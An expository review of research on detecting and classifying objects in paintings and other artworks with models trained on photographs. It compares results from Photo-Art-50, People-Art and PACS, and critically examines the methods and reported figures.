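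For comparison, the pair used Faster R-CNN, a region-based detector trained on photographs, which scores up to 300 boxes separately in each painting. The painting's score is that of its best box:

painting score = highest "sheep" score among its boxes

The rest of the landscape cannot dilute the detector's score. For sheep, the detector's AP was 70.6, compared with 48.7 for the classifier trained on photographs and 68.8 for the classifier trained on paintings. The photo-trained classifier therefore did poorly on sheep mostly because they were small, rather than because they were painted. Crowley and Zisserman also found that the classifier's score was typically low when the detector's best box was small.

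Over all ten classes, the detector, which used a 16-layer network, had a mean AP of 62.7. The classifier scored 56.8 with the same type of network, so scoring boxes separately raised mean AP by about six points. With a ResNet, the classifier scored 62.3, almost as high as the detector.

The detector also had a drawback, because its boxes cut out the surroundings. It confidently labelled a dragonfly as an aeroplane, although the dragonfly was hovering above a table of fruit. The AP for chairs fell from 57.3 to 32.8. Among the top fifty paintings for each class, the classifier was right 93.4% of the time and the detector 89.6%. The detector did better only beyond about the 220th painting, where no easy cases were left.

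A weighted sum of the two scores, 0.3 for the classifier and 0.7 for the detector, reached a mean AP of 68.5, closing about half of the gap to the painting-trained classifier's 75.0. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the combination does, because a detector trained on paintings might score above 75.0, and the dataset has no bounding boxes to train one.

### Which classes transfer

The table gives the AP for each class from the 2016 study, ordered from the smallest loss to the largest. Comparing classes by points lost is fairer than comparing them by AP, because a high AP is easier to reach for a common class. Boats appear in a quarter of the test paintings and aeroplanes in fewer than 3%.

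| Class | Classifier, trained on photographs | Classifier, trained on paintings | Points lost | Detector, trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 81.9 | 85.7 | 3.8 | 80.0 |
| Boat | 88.7 | 94.3 | 5.6 | 88.8 |
| Cow | 62.4 | 68.3 | 5.9 | 65.1 |
| Aeroplane | 69.4 | 77.1 | 7.7 | 67.4 |
| Horse | 73.5 | 83.5 | 10.0 | 79.6 |
| Bird | 42.0 | 54.1 | 12.1 | 36.2 |
| Dog | 50.5 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 57.6 |
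| Sheep | 48.7 | 68.8 | 20.1 | 70.6 |
| Chair | 57.3 | 78.7 | 21.4 | 32.8 |
| Dining table | 48.4 | 76.3 | 27.9 | 48.7 |

Crowley and Zisserman think that classifiers do well on trains, boats and horses because painters and photographers depict them in similar ways. A horse, for example, usually stands side-on in a fairly rigid pose.

Performance dropped most on furniture, and the detector did not help. The authors attribute the drop to the very different shapes and styles of painted chairs and tables, and add that furniture is hard to classify even in photographs. The second reason cannot explain much of the drop, because the classifier trained on paintings did well on both classes. That classifier may have learned cues that photographs lack, such as the pose of someone seated for a portrait.

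Another of their explanations is that designs have changed. Photographs of aeroplanes mostly show modern airliners, while the paintings often show Spitfires. A classifier trained on only 87 paintings of aeroplanes beat one trained on 670 photographs. Yet the drop in performance was smaller for aeroplanes than for the average class, and it was smallest for trains, although the painted trains are mostly steam engines. In 2014 the pair were surprised that vehicles did so well and suggested that the features that identify them persist when designs change, as masts and water do for boats. In this dataset, old designs seem to have reduced performance on vehicles less than small size reduced it on sheep.

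Old objects cause more trouble when a system has to name everything in a picture. In *Improving object detection in paintings based on time contexts*, Marinescu, Reshetnikov and Moré López (2020) applied a detector trained on photographs of eighty everyday classes to a painting by Alonso Cano. It labelled an inkwell a cell phone and the crucified Christ a bicycle. They therefore compiled the date when each class came into use and had the program reject any label for an object that came into use after the painting was made, or replace it with the next most probable label that fits the date. The filter removes anachronistic labels, but the detector still can't identify an inkwell because it has no class for one.

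Users can search the full collection for any class, but some classes work better than others. In the 2015 system, a user types a word, and the program downloads about 200 photographs from Google, trains a classifier on them, and returns a ranking of all 210,000 paintings in roughly seven seconds. Crowley and Zisserman tried 200 words and checked the top fifty paintings for each. Words such as "person", "horse" and "woodland" worked well. "Hand" and "eye" did not, because an eye fills the frame in a photograph but may be a few pixels wide in a painting. "Wheel" mostly returned other round things. The 2016 version searches 60 million boxes and finds wheels on carriages, but for "tie" it returns some abstract V shapes as well as ties. According to Crowley's doctoral thesis, *Visual recognition in art using machine learning*, the research produced more than 250,000 new object annotations on 93,000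 Art UK paintings.

Such searches can mislead historians. Crowley and Zisserman put the trains their system had found in date order and inferred that trains first appeared in paintings in the early 1900s, but Turner painted a train in *Rain, Steam, and Speed* in 1844. A classifier trained on photographs ranks the paintings that look most like photographs highest, so it is unlikely to rank Turner's blurred engine highly.

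### Why realistic oil painting is comparatively easy

In the terms Westlake and colleagues took from Willats, a realistic oil painting differs from a photograph mainly in its marks, and usually keeps the perspective, shading and colour of a photograph. The marks probably matter less in these experiments than in a gallery, because most brush strokes disappear when a program shrinks the image to 256 pixels.

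Gonthier and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that oil paintings are close to photographs. When they fine-tuned a photo-trained network on 80,000 artworks from WikiArt, its early layers hardly changed, whereas an earlier study had found that fine-tuning on nearly monochrome drawings altered these layers. They concluded that paintings are statistically closer to photographs than drawings are, though this rests on comparing two separate experiments. Crowley and Zisserman made a similar judgment when they limited their Google searches to photographs, because the other results tended to be clip art, which they considered even less like oil paintings. They did not test their ten classes in other media, whereas the later COCO-O benchmark does test modern detectors this way.

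The choice of classes also makes the task easier. All ten come from a photographic benchmark, and *Weakly Supervised Object Detection in Artworks* (2018) notes that most such studies look for things found in both photographs and paintings, such as cars, bottles and animals. Some subjects of historical art, like angels, can't be photographed, so detecting them requires other methods, such as weak supervision from labels on whole paintings.

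Abstraction is a harder problem. Crowley and Zisserman name it as one cause of their classifier's errors, but only a few of their paintings are highly abstract and they give no scores by style. *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* gives clearer evidence of this difficulty. Its detector was trained on photographs repainted with the colours and textures of artworks, but still missed stick figures and people whose shapes the artist had heavily altered.

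## Fifty object classes in photographs and art, and models built from parts

Crowley and Zisserman's results cover only oil paintings, so they provide little information about cartoons, sketches or children's drawings. The Bath group built Photo-Art-50, a dataset that covers this wider range. It has 50 object classes, including horses, teapots, beer mugs and the Eiffel Tower, with 90 to 138 images each. About half the images in each class are photographs and half are artworks, which range from oil paintings to stick figures.

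Cai and colleagues used the dataset to compare classifiers, training each one on photographs, artworks or a mixture, and testing it separately on photographs and on artworks. They used 30 training images per class, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

The simplest method in the comparison is the bag of words. It describes many small patches of an image by their gradient directions, using a descriptor called SIFT, and assigns each patch to the most similar of 1,000 typical patches, or "words". It then counts the words in the whole image and in each quarter, so it records only a rough layout. The CNN classifier works like Crowley and Zisserman's, with features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs. The part graph is the Bath group's own model.

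| Trained on | Tested on | Bag of SIFT words | Deformable part model | CNN | Part graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 84 | 88 | 97 | 85 |
| Mixture | Photographs | 80 | 85 | 96 | 90 |
| Artworks | Photographs | 64 | 78 | 91 | 83 |
| Artworks | Artworks | 74 | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Mixture | Artworks | 69 | 80 | 87 | 89 |
| Photographs | Artworks | 44 | 68 | 73 | 83 |

When classifiers trained on photographs were tested on artworks instead of photographs, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for the bag of words, 24 for the CNN, 20 for the deformable part model and only 2 for the part graph.

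Compared with controls trained on artworks, classifiers trained on photographs scored lower on the artwork test images, by 30 points for the bag of words, 16 for the CNN, 15 for the part model and 6 for the part graph. The graph still lost the least, but its loss was larger than its 2-point drop from photographs to art, because the art-trained graph did better on art than the photo-trained graph did on photographs.

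The choice of features also mattered. A bag of words built on HOG scored 72 on photographs and 29 on artworks. The same method applied to a map of the image's edges fell from 70 to 40, and another descriptor based on blurred edges fell from 77 to 50. Edges therefore seem to carry over to art better than other gradients, although the losses are still large.

### How the part graph works

*Learning Graphs to Model Visual Objects across Different Depictive Styles* (Wu, Cai and Hall, 2014) introduced the part graph. Like the deformable part model, it describes an object by eight parts with HOG features, but it links every part to every other part instead of only to the root. This makes 56 links, counting each direction separately. Training also sets a weight for each part and link. The graph stores two appearance labels for each part instead of one, so a horse's head can match either a photographed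 head or a drawn one.

Training starts by locating the eight parts in every training image of a class. Marking them by hand would be slow, so Wu and colleagues used a pretrained deformable part model to find them. They argue that approximate positions are good enough.

The program then describes each part with 31 numbers that summarize the gradients around it, and each link by the length and angle of the line between its two parts. It divides lengths into nine bins and angles into eighteen, and spreads each value over neighbouring bins so that a small shift changes the description only slightly.

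To learn the appearance labels, the program collects the same part from all the training images, for example thirty horse heads. It then uses k-means clustering to split them into two groups of similar heads, without being told which images are photographs. For each group, it trains a linear classifier to distinguish those heads from the horse's other parts and from patches of background. These two classifiers are the part's two labels.

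The last step is to learn 64 weights, one for each part and link, with a structured support vector machine. It learns to choose a whole arrangement, in this case an assignment of all eight parts to positions in the image, whereas an ordinary support vector machine learns to give a single yes or no. It adjusts the weights until the correct assignment outscores the wrong ones in the training images. Distinctive parts and rigid links should end up with high weights. Wu and colleagues expect a person's head to count for more than an arm, which is easily confused with an animal's foreleg.

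To search a new image, the program finds the ten most promising positions for each part. It then chooses one position per part to maximize

score = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂) + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · rᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ₁ and sᵢ₂ measure how well the image at the chosen position fits the two labels of part i, rᵢⱼ measures how well the line from part i to part j fits the learned length and angle, and the w's are the learned weights. If a drawn head scores 0.2 on one label and 0.8 on the other, the program uses the 0.8, so the drawing is not penalized for looking unlike a photograph.

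Ten positions for each of eight parts give 100 million combinations. The program therefore breaks the search into smaller problems and combines their solutions, which takes about five seconds per image. For detection, it draws a box that covers all the matched parts. For classification, it picks the class whose model scores highest among the fifty.

### What the two labels learn from photographs alone

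Wu and colleagues always trained on 15 photographs and 15 artworks per class. They report that the two labels then correspond to photographs and art. This is plausible, since the clustering would probably separate such different kinds of image.

The graph's score of 83 in the last row of the table comes from training on photographs only, and in that case the role of the labels is unclear. The clustering has no information about style, so given thirty photographs of horses, it would still split the heads into two groups, perhaps dark and pale horses, or heads facing left and right. Neither label would represent the look of a pencil line. Cai and colleagues describe the labels as covering the appearance of parts in both photographs and artworks, but do not explain how a graph trained on photographs could acquire a label for art.

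If the experiments followed the published procedure, the graph's robustness must come from its links and weights, or from the extra flexibility of two photographic labels. If some artworks entered the training, for example through the part model that located the parts, then 83 overstates the performance of a system trained only on photographs. It is unclear from the published description which happened.

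### Does structure survive a change of depiction?

The Bath group concluded that the spatial arrangement of parts matters more than their appearance for recognition across depictions. They point out that the deformable part model beats a bag of words built on the same HOG features, and that the part graph, which has more links between parts, beats the deformable part model.

But these models differ in more than their spatial structure, and an experiment by Wu and colleagues separates the effects of the different components. They trained four detectors on the mixture of photographs and artworks and tested them on both.

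| Detector | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| Part graph, one label per part, learned weights | 71.1 |
| Deformable part model | 83.5 |
| Part graph, two labels per part, no learned weights | 85.8 |
| Part graph, two labels per part, learned weights | 89.1 |

Adding the extra label raised the graph's mean AP by 18 points, while learning the weights raised it by about 3. With only one label, the fully linked graph did worse than the deformable part model, which has far fewer links. In this experiment, most of the graph's advantage came from storing separate appearances and little, if any, from its structure. Training the one-label graph on photographs and testing it on art would be a more direct test, but neither paper includes that result.

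The photo-trained graph was also less robust in detection than in classification. Its mean AP was 89 on photographs and 71 on artworks, compared with 96 and 73 for the deformable part model. Cai and colleagues consider the difference between 71 and 73 too small to be meaningful. A graph trained on artworks reached 88 when tested on artworks, so training on photographs instead lowered its score by 17 points, compared with 11 for the deformable part model.

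The same graph lost 2 points in classification but 18 in detection, and the difference between the two measures does not seem to fully explain the gap. Accuracy and mean average precision (AP) are different scales, and detection is more sensitive to style in one respect. A classifier compares the scores of fifty models on a single image, so an unusual style that lowers all of them equally does no harm. Average precision ranks boxes from many images together, so it suffers if some styles get lower scores than others. But this should also apply to the deformable part model, which lost about 20 points in both tasks. Hall and colleagues, and later Boulton and Hall, describe the part graph as the one method whose performance does not drop across depictions, but that is true only of the classification results.

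Westlake and colleagues rejected the graph for People-Art, their collection of people in 43 styles, because training it requires a good deformable part model to locate the parts first, and that model does badly on their images. Otherwise, they would have had to mark eight points by hand on each of the 1,324 people in the training images. The graph's good results come from a dataset where the object fills much of the picture and an ordinary part model already works well.

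### Models with little or no appearance

In earlier work that tested structure more directly, Xiao, Song and Hall, from the same group, classified objects only by how their regions connect (2011). Their program turns an image into a graph of regions and computes the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are joined and how many links each node has. The eigenvalues summarize the pattern of connections and ignore colour and texture. For example, three regions in a row give the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3, while three regions that all touch each other give 0, 3 and 3.

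According to Hall and colleagues, this method was more than 85% accurate on thirteen classes that mixed photographs and art. Wu and Hall then tested it on twenty classes in *Modelling Visual Objects Invariant to Depictive Style*, where its accuracy was between 13% and 25%, compared with 5% for guessing. Structure alone therefore carries some information about the class, but too little to be useful.

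Wu and Hall's own model added a crude description of shape. It divides an image into regions, nested from coarse to fine, and gives each region a probability of being a circle, square, triangle, trapezium, other polygon or none of these. The regions are the nodes of a graph, and each link records the displacement between the centres of two regions. The model of a class is the median graph, the one with the smallest total difference from all the training graphs. The program then deletes nodes that rarely match the training images, since these probably come from the background.

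When trained on ten photographs per class and tested on artworks, this model was right 64% of the time, compared with 47% for a bag of SIFT words and 23% for structure alone. When trained on ten artworks per class and tested on photographs, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 51% and 25%. Across all the training patterns, its accuracy ranged from 56% to 67%, while that of the bag of words ranged from 43% to 70%.

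This is better evidence for the group's view than the later part graph, because the model had no labels for photographic or artistic texture. The tests make the model look a little more stable than it is, though. Wu and Hall trained on only five photographs per class for the test on photographs, where the bag of words beat the model by 70% to 61%. They used larger training sets in the tests on art, which may have hidden part of the loss. They also chose images with uncluttered backgrounds, and report that the method fails on small objects in complicated scenes. The arrangement of parts, together with their rough shape, survived the change from photographs to art in these tests.

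People do seem to rely on the arrangement of parts. Boulton and Hall, in *Under Material Skin Lie the Bones of Identity*, discuss a 2018 experiment in which Kubilius and colleagues showed people pictures for a tenth of a second. People recognized close to 100% of the objects in artworks but only about 80% of those in photographs. A neural network did worse than people on all the artworks, but clearly better than they did on photographs cut into blocks and shuffled. Boulton and Hall infer that the network used local patterns, which survive shuffling, while people used the spatial relations between parts, which shuffling disrupts. The test was small, with ten classes of twelve images each, and it doesn't show whether a part graph captures the relations that people use.

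### Why standard domain adaptation failed

If photographs and artworks differ in some regular way, a program might learn the difference from unlabelled artworks and correct for it. Cai and colleagues tried two methods that were successful at the time at adapting between collections of photographs. Both reduce the features of the photographs and of the artworks to the few dimensions along which each group varies most. Subspace alignment finds a linear transformation that maps one set of dimensions onto the other. The geodesic flow kernel constructs a smooth path between the two sets and compares images using all the intermediate sets of dimensions along it.

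Neither adaptation method helped. A plain linear classifier on SIFT features, trained on photographs, classified 36% of the artworks correctly. The geodesic flow kernel scored 31% or 32%, depending on the version, and subspace alignment scored 29%. Reducing the dimensions without any adaptation gave 30% or 31%, so the reduction lowered accuracy by about five points and the adaptation recovered almost none of that loss. Training on art and testing on photographs followed the same pattern, with 54% for the plain classifier and 45% to 50% for the adapted ones.

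Cai and colleagues blame the size of the gap, which was unusually large by their Kullback–Leibler measure. Boulton and Hall cite a similar comparison for PACS, a newer dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average divergence between its training and test images was 0.85, against 0.07 for a benchmark of four photograph collections. A linear transformation also seems poorly suited to the problem, because leaving the fur out of a drawing does more than shift the features by a regular amount.

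The Bath group's other measurements of the gap are less reliable. Cai and colleagues argued that classifiers trained on art did better on photographs than classifiers trained on photographs did on art because artworks vary far more than photographs. They treated each image as a list of pixel values and computed the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the images differ most. They concluded that artworks vary about 1,000 times more, but the values they print are 2.65 million for photographs and 3,420 for artworks, which would mean photographs vary about 775 times more.

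They may have swapped the two values or misprinted an exponent. A ratio of that size is hard to believe in either direction, because both kinds of image use the same range of pixel values. They also say they used all 10,356 images in the dataset, although fifty classes of at most 138 images each total no more than 6,900. Hall and colleagues, who report the same benchmark, leave out the eigenvalues and call the idea of greater variation untested. The classification table is better evidence for that idea, since the bag-of-words model trained on art scored 64 on photographs, while the one trained on photographs scored 44 on art.

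The group's figure of 67% for the distances between class centres has no such contradiction, but it is based on four numbers per image, which probably capture little more than broad areas of light and dark. On that measure, a sketch on white paper would be far from any photograph, whatever the sketch shows.

### Teaching a part model with its own best guesses

One form of adaptation did help. Cai and colleagues trained a deformable part model for each class on photographs, ran all fifty models on the unlabelled artworks, and added the most confidently classified artworks to the training set. They kept an artwork if its highest class score was above −0.8 and exceeded the second-highest by more than 0.1. For example, a painted giraffe that scores −0.5 as a giraffe and −0.9 as a horse is added to the giraffe training images. A sketch that scores −0.5 as a horse and −0.55 as a camel is left out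 because the margin is only 0.05. About 580 artworks passed, roughly twelve per class, and 5% of them had the wrong label.

Retraining on this larger set raised the mean AP for detection on artworks from 73 to 78. A part model trained on artworks scored 84, so the method closed about half the gap. Hall and colleagues report a smaller gain in classification, from 68% to 72%. Cai and colleagues give 78% for the same classification test, but this is also their detection score, so they probably copied it into the wrong table.

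The procedure has an advantage that a user would not have. It learned from the test artworks themselves, though without their labels. The researchers also chose the two cut-offs partly to keep the error rate low, which they could only measure by checking the true labels. *Beyond Photo-Domain Object Recognition* (Cai, Wu and Hall, 2015), a third account of the work, claims only that the method bridges the gap "to some extent". Later methods apply the same idea of learning from confident guesses to neural detectors.

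### Boulton and Hall's random layer

By 2019, most work on the problem had moved to neural networks and domain generalization. Boulton and Hall tested whether the sophisticated training methods of the time were worth their complexity. They used PACS, which shows seven classes in four styles. A network trains on three styles and must then classify images in the fourth.

The comparison methods use meta-learning, which simulates the real test during training. In each training step, the program treats one of the available styles as new and adjusts the network so that what it learns from the other styles also helps on that one.

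Boulton and Hall tried a much simpler alternative, which was to set the last layer of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, to random weights and keep it fixed instead of training it, so that only the earlier layers could learn. This layer has 4,096 weights for each class, which define a direction in the space of the network's features. The network chooses the class whose direction best matches the image. Boulton and Hall reasoned that, with the directions fixed, photographs and sketches of a dog could lie at different distances along the "dog" direction without being confused with other classes.

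| Method | Art paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AlexNet | 61.2 | 65.7 | 88.1 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| Random last layer | 60.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 63.0 | 70.0 |
| MLDG (meta-learning) | 66.2 | 66.9 | 88.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 |
| MetaReg (meta-learning) | 69.8 | 70.4 | 91.1 | 59.3 | 72.6 |

Each column gives the percentage correct on the style left out of training. The random layer equalled MLDG on average and was 2.6 points behind MetaReg. Boulton and Hall report that each of the three methods improved on its own plain AlexNet baseline by two to three points. They conclude that better ways of separating classes help little because the network's representation of objects limits accuracy. They think the network relies too much on texture and that only a representation of structure and shape would generalize.

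The experiment supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Several ways of training the same network gave similar results, which suggests a limit in its features. But most of the random layer's gain came from sketches, and on paintings it did slightly worse than the plain network and almost ten points worse than MetaReg. Boulton and Hall did not test any structural model on PACS, so their case for structure rests on the earlier part graph. Crowley and Zisserman's results on oil paintings also fit the idea that representation matters, but the improvement came from deeper networks with no explicit model of parts. The scores for photographs are not a fair test of an unseen style, because AlexNet was pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

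In their later paper, Boulton and Hall trained a larger network, Inception-v3, on all four PACS styles. They recorded how strongly each layer's filters responded to an image and used the responses to predict its style or object class. Responses from the early layers predicted style well and object class badly, and those from the later layers did the opposite. They took this as evidence that the network learns separate patterns for each depiction and merges them into one class, without learning what the depictions have in common. When they left a style out of training, accuracy on that style still fell.

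This criticism also applies to the part graph. Its two labels per part are separate appearance models, and the program uses whichever matches better. According to Wu and colleagues' own figures, these labels accounted for most of the improvement. Two labels may be enough for a dataset divided into photographs and art, but "art" includes woodcuts, stick figures and oil paintings. In the doctoral thesis that grew out of this research, *Modelling Visual Objects Regardless of Depictive Style*, Wu (2015) concedes that capturing the variation in appearance as more styles are added is still an open question.

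Boulton and Hall considered training on far more art as a remedy but judged it impracticable. They argued that this would require a vast number of images, and that existing training sets are so heavily photographic that the network would favour photographs anyway. Image-text models have since weakened the practical part of this objection, because they train on web images that include a great deal of art.

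## People in 43 styles: the People-Art dataset

Detectors did so well on Photo-Art-50 that Cai and colleagues built a harder test, People-Art, whose only class is people. Artists draw people in nearly every style, so the dataset covers a wide range of depictions. Of its 43 styles, 41 are art movements from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. The other two are photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and cartoons from Google searches.

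The dataset has 1,627 images for training, 1,387 for validation (choosing a detector's settings) and 1,617 for testing. About a third of them contain people. In the test set, 520 images show 1,083 labelled people, and any box a detector draws on the other 1,097 images is an error. This makes People-Art a stricter test than the Picasso paintings, which all contain a person, usually painted large.

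Westlake and colleagues say that the 41 movements cover the full range of marks and projections that Willats described, but they also note that the dataset leaves out African, Babylonian, Chinese and Egyptian art, the Bayeux Tapestry, stained glass and photographs of sculpture. These gaps weaken their claim, since Egyptian figures, with the head in profile and the shoulders facing forward, are among the best-known departures from linear perspective. WikiArt also seems to favour artists who lived or studied in Europe and North America, according to *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer*. A high score on People-Art is therefore evidence of good performance on a wide range of mostly Western art.

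*DEArt* (2022), which introduced a dataset of European art, objects to using a single class for people. It points out that most detection research on art looks only for people, while a historian needs to know whether a person is a monk, a king or a knight to begin to understand the scene. The objection is fair for art history but matters less for the cross-depiction problem, where it is useful to change the style and keep the object the same.

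### Fine-tuning on photographs and on art

Westlake and colleagues tested the same photo-tuned and art-tuned versions of Fast R-CNN on the People-Art test set as on the Picasso paintings. The scores are AP50, and the last column comes from a layout experiment described below.

| Network | Tuned on photographs | Tuned on People-Art | Tuned on People-Art, region pooled to one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
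| CaffeNet | 36 | 46 | 34 |
| VGG1024 | 36 | 51 | 35 |
| VGG16 | 43 | 59 | 40 |

Tuning on art instead of photographs raised the score by 10 to 16 points. (The paper's text gives the best result as 58, the number later papers quote.) The authors conclude that networks trained only on photographs overfit to them. This is convincing because the detector's design stayed the same. However, the group chose the training settings using People-Art, and it is unclear whether the photo-tuned networks used the same ones, so some of the gain may come from the settings.

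A deformable part model trained on People-Art scored 33, lower than any of the CNNs tuned on photographs. A year earlier, Cai and colleagues had found that the part model outperformed R-CNN tuned on photographs, 32 to 26, although R-CNN reached 40 after tuning on art. The part model's advantage on these images therefore disappeared with the next generation of CNN detectors.

YOLO, trained on photographs, scored 45 on an early version of the dataset, about the same as a VGG16 network also tuned on photographs. It had led that network by 20 points on the Picasso paintings, which suggests that much of that lead came from Picasso's large, central figures. Westlake and colleagues tried to fine-tune YOLO on People-Art, but training became unstable, perhaps because so few regions contain a person.

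VGG16 had scored 50 on the validation images when trained on the training images alone. It scored 59 on the test images after the group added the validation images to the training set, which raised the number of training pictures with people from 521 to 963. The test images may also be easier, but the improvement suggests that the network would have benefited from even more art to train on.

### Learning from pictures without people

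Of all the changes to settings, changing the choice of negative examples, the regions from which a network learns what is not a person, gave the largest gain. Fast R-CNN normally treats a region as a person if it overlaps a true box by at least 0.5, treats it as background if the overlap is from 0.1 up to 0.5, and ignores it if the overlap is below 0.1. The lower limit roughly selects for hard examples, since a region that contains a shoulder is easier to mistake for a person than a patch of sky is.

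On People-Art, this rule excludes 1,106 of the 1,627 training images, because they contain no people and so have no region that overlaps a person. Westlake and colleagues removed the lower limit so that training could use every background region. On the validation images, AP50 rose from 33.7 to 42.5 for CaffeNet, from 38.4 to 42.6 for VGG1024 and from 43.9 to 50.0 for VGG16.

They had expected a gain for two reasons. The new regions include animals, whose faces resemble human ones. The regions also show the network artistic styles without people, which helps it separate style from people. If thick brush strokes appeared only in training regions on or near a figure, for example, the network might learn to treat the strokes as a sign of a person. The experiment does not show which reason matters more.

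The group also tried leaving out regions with an overlap between 0.4 and 0.6, on the theory that these ambiguous examples hinder the network's learning. This almost always lowered the score.

### Which layers transfer

Westlake and colleagues tested how much of the network needs fine-tuning by freezing different numbers of the early convolutional layers at the values learned from ImageNet photographs and training the rest. Freezing up to three or four layers made no significant difference to the score, but it fell rapidly when they froze five or more. They concluded that the first three or four layers transfer from photographs to art and that the later ones have to be retrained.

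The result fits Gonthier and colleagues' later finding that a network's early layers hardly change when it trains on WikiArt. Three or four layers are nearly all of the five convolutional layers in CaffeNet and VGG1024, but VGG16 has thirteen. The best number of frozen layers also varied between zero and three across settings, which the authors think may be chance variation in training.

It is also unclear whether the later layers needed retraining because of art. Earlier research had found that later layers transfer less well even between sets of photographs, and the networks here also had to switch from classifying whole images to detecting people. Repeating the test with photographs of people would show how much of the retraining is due to the new task, but the paper reports no such control. The difference between 43 and 59 is better evidence that art itself requires different features.

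### Removing the layout

Westlake and colleagues also removed most of a neural network's information about layout to test the Bath group's idea that the arrangement of parts survives a change of depiction.

In Fast R-CNN, this information comes from the grid of strongest filter responses that it records for each region. Suppose the grid has only two cells, one above the other, and the network has one filter for heads and one for feet. An upright figure gives a strong head response in the top cell and a strong foot response in the bottom one. For an upside-down figure, the two are reversed. If the grid has a single cell, both figures give a strong head response and a strong foot response, so the network can't tell them apart. In VGG16, the standard grid has 7 by 7 cells, each with responses from 512 filters, so pooling to a single cell reduces the description of a region from 25,088 numbers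 to 512.

When the grid was reduced to a single cell, the score of VGG16 fine-tuned on art fell from 59 to 40, and the other two networks lost 12 and 16 points. Each did worse than the same network with its full grid, fine-tuned only on photographs. Westlake and colleagues take this as support for the claim that structure is invariant across depictive styles.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that a detector of people in art works better with information about where in a region its features occur. The same is probably true for photographs, but the group did not test that by removing the grid. A direct test of invariance would remove the grid from a photo-trained network and compare the effect on art and on photographs. If layout changes less than texture does across depictions, the removal should reduce accuracy more on art.

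Besides removing the layout of the body, the single cell makes it harder to judge how well a box fits. A tight box around a painted woman and a box twice the size can give the same strongest responses, so the network has no basis for choosing the better box or correcting the worse one. Some of the 19 points were therefore probably lost on people the network recognized but boxed badly. The smaller input also doesn't fit the pre-trained weights of the next layer, so that layer presumably had to be trained from scratch.

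Using a single cell still works to some extent, with a score of 40. The filters in the later layers respond to fairly large patches of a picture, so a single filter may still capture the arrangement of a face.

### What the best detector got wrong

Westlake and colleagues sorted their best network's boxes into correct ones, badly placed ones and background. Most errors among the network's most confident boxes were due to poor placement, but background errors were more common among the less confident ones. When the network returned 1,088 boxes, the number of labelled people by the group's count, poor placement was still slightly more common than background errors.

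Some badly placed boxes left out limbs or the lower body, and others enclosed several people. Suppose two figures, each 50 pixels wide and 200 tall, stand side by side with a gap of 10 pixels. A box around both is 110 pixels wide, and its intersection over union with each figure is only 0.45. The box covers both people, but it counts as one false alarm and two misses. The background errors included mammals, which have faces and bodies like people, while other mistakes had no obvious cause.

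The region proposals were not to blame. Selective Search provided a usable region for 98% of the people in the test set.

Some apparent detection errors are labeling errors. *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* shows two test images in which its detector found people the annotators had missed, one a faint figure and the other a head near the edge of the picture. The scoring counts these correct detections as false alarms, which can lower a better detector's score. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there are, so their effect on the scores is unknown.

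The number of people in the test set varies between papers, from 1,083 to 1,137. Part of the difference may come from figures marked as "difficult", which Westlake and colleagues leave out. A detector that scored 58 on the smaller set would lose about 3 points if it missed all 54 extra people, so small differences in score between papers mean little.

### Scores by art movement

Westlake and colleagues published no scores for individual movements. *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* suggests testing each style separately but leaves this to future work. This would be difficult because the test set has 1,083 people in 43 styles, or about 25 per style, so a few missed figures could change a style's score by many points.

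Scores by movement would also be hard to interpret, because detectors do much worse on small figures than on large ones. A ranking of movements could therefore reflect figure size as much as abstraction.

### The record since 2016

Later detectors raised the score considerably, but not all of the papers report the same measure. The table gives AP50 and AP50:95 separately.

| Year | Detector | Labels from art used in training | AP50 | AP50:95 |
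|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | R-CNN | None | 26 | – |
| 2015 | R-CNN | Boxes | 40 | – |
| 2015 | YOLO | None | 45 | – |
| 2016 | Fast R-CNN, VGG16 | None | 43 | – |
| 2016 | Fast R-CNN, VGG16 | Boxes | 59 | – |
| 2020 | Classifier on a photo-trained Faster R-CNN | Person present or not | 58.3 | – |
| 2021 | Faster R-CNN, trained on repainted photographs | None | 68 | 36 |
| 2022 | Detection transformer | None | 51.1 | 31.2 |
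| 2022 | Detection transformer | Boxes | 72.8 | 42.8 |
| 2022 | Detection transformer, with added unlabelled art | Boxes | 73.8 | 44.3 |
| 2024 | GLIP, open-vocabulary | None | – | 56 |

The 2020 result comes from *Multiple instance learning on deep features for weakly supervised object detection* (Gonthier, Ladjal and Gousseau, 2020). The training images were labeled only for whether they contained a person, yet their program matched the detector that Westlake and colleagues had trained with boxes. However, the program's regions and features came from a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs with boxes around everyday objects, including people. Two weakly supervised methods without this pretraining scored 10.0 and 3.4.

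Gonthier and colleagues attribute the score of 3.4 to Selective Search, which they say fails completely on non-photographic images. But Westlake and colleagues measured 98% recall for Selective Search on People-Art, and their Fast R-CNN scored 59 using its regions, which would be impossible if none were usable. Selective Search probably didn't cause the 3.4, at least on this dataset.

The 2021 result of 68 came from a detector trained on photographs that a program had repainted in the styles of artworks. Springstein and Althaus (2022), in *Semi-supervised Human Pose Estimation in Art-historical Images*, returned to training on real art. They replaced the People-Art images with the largest versions on WikiArt and added pictures of mammals that detectors had often mistaken for people. They then fine-tuned a COCO-pre-trained detection transformer on the new version.

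They also used 318,869 artworks without boxes. One copy of the detector, the teacher, marks people in an unlabelled artwork, and the program keeps only the boxes with a confidence of at least 0.9. A second copy, the student, learns to find the same boxes in a more heavily altered version of the picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so it improves as the student does. When the only labels came from photographs, adding the unlabelled art raised AP50:95 from 31.2 to 37.0. Adding the roughly 1,300 labelled people in the People-Art training set instead raised it to 42.8, and adding both gave 44.3.

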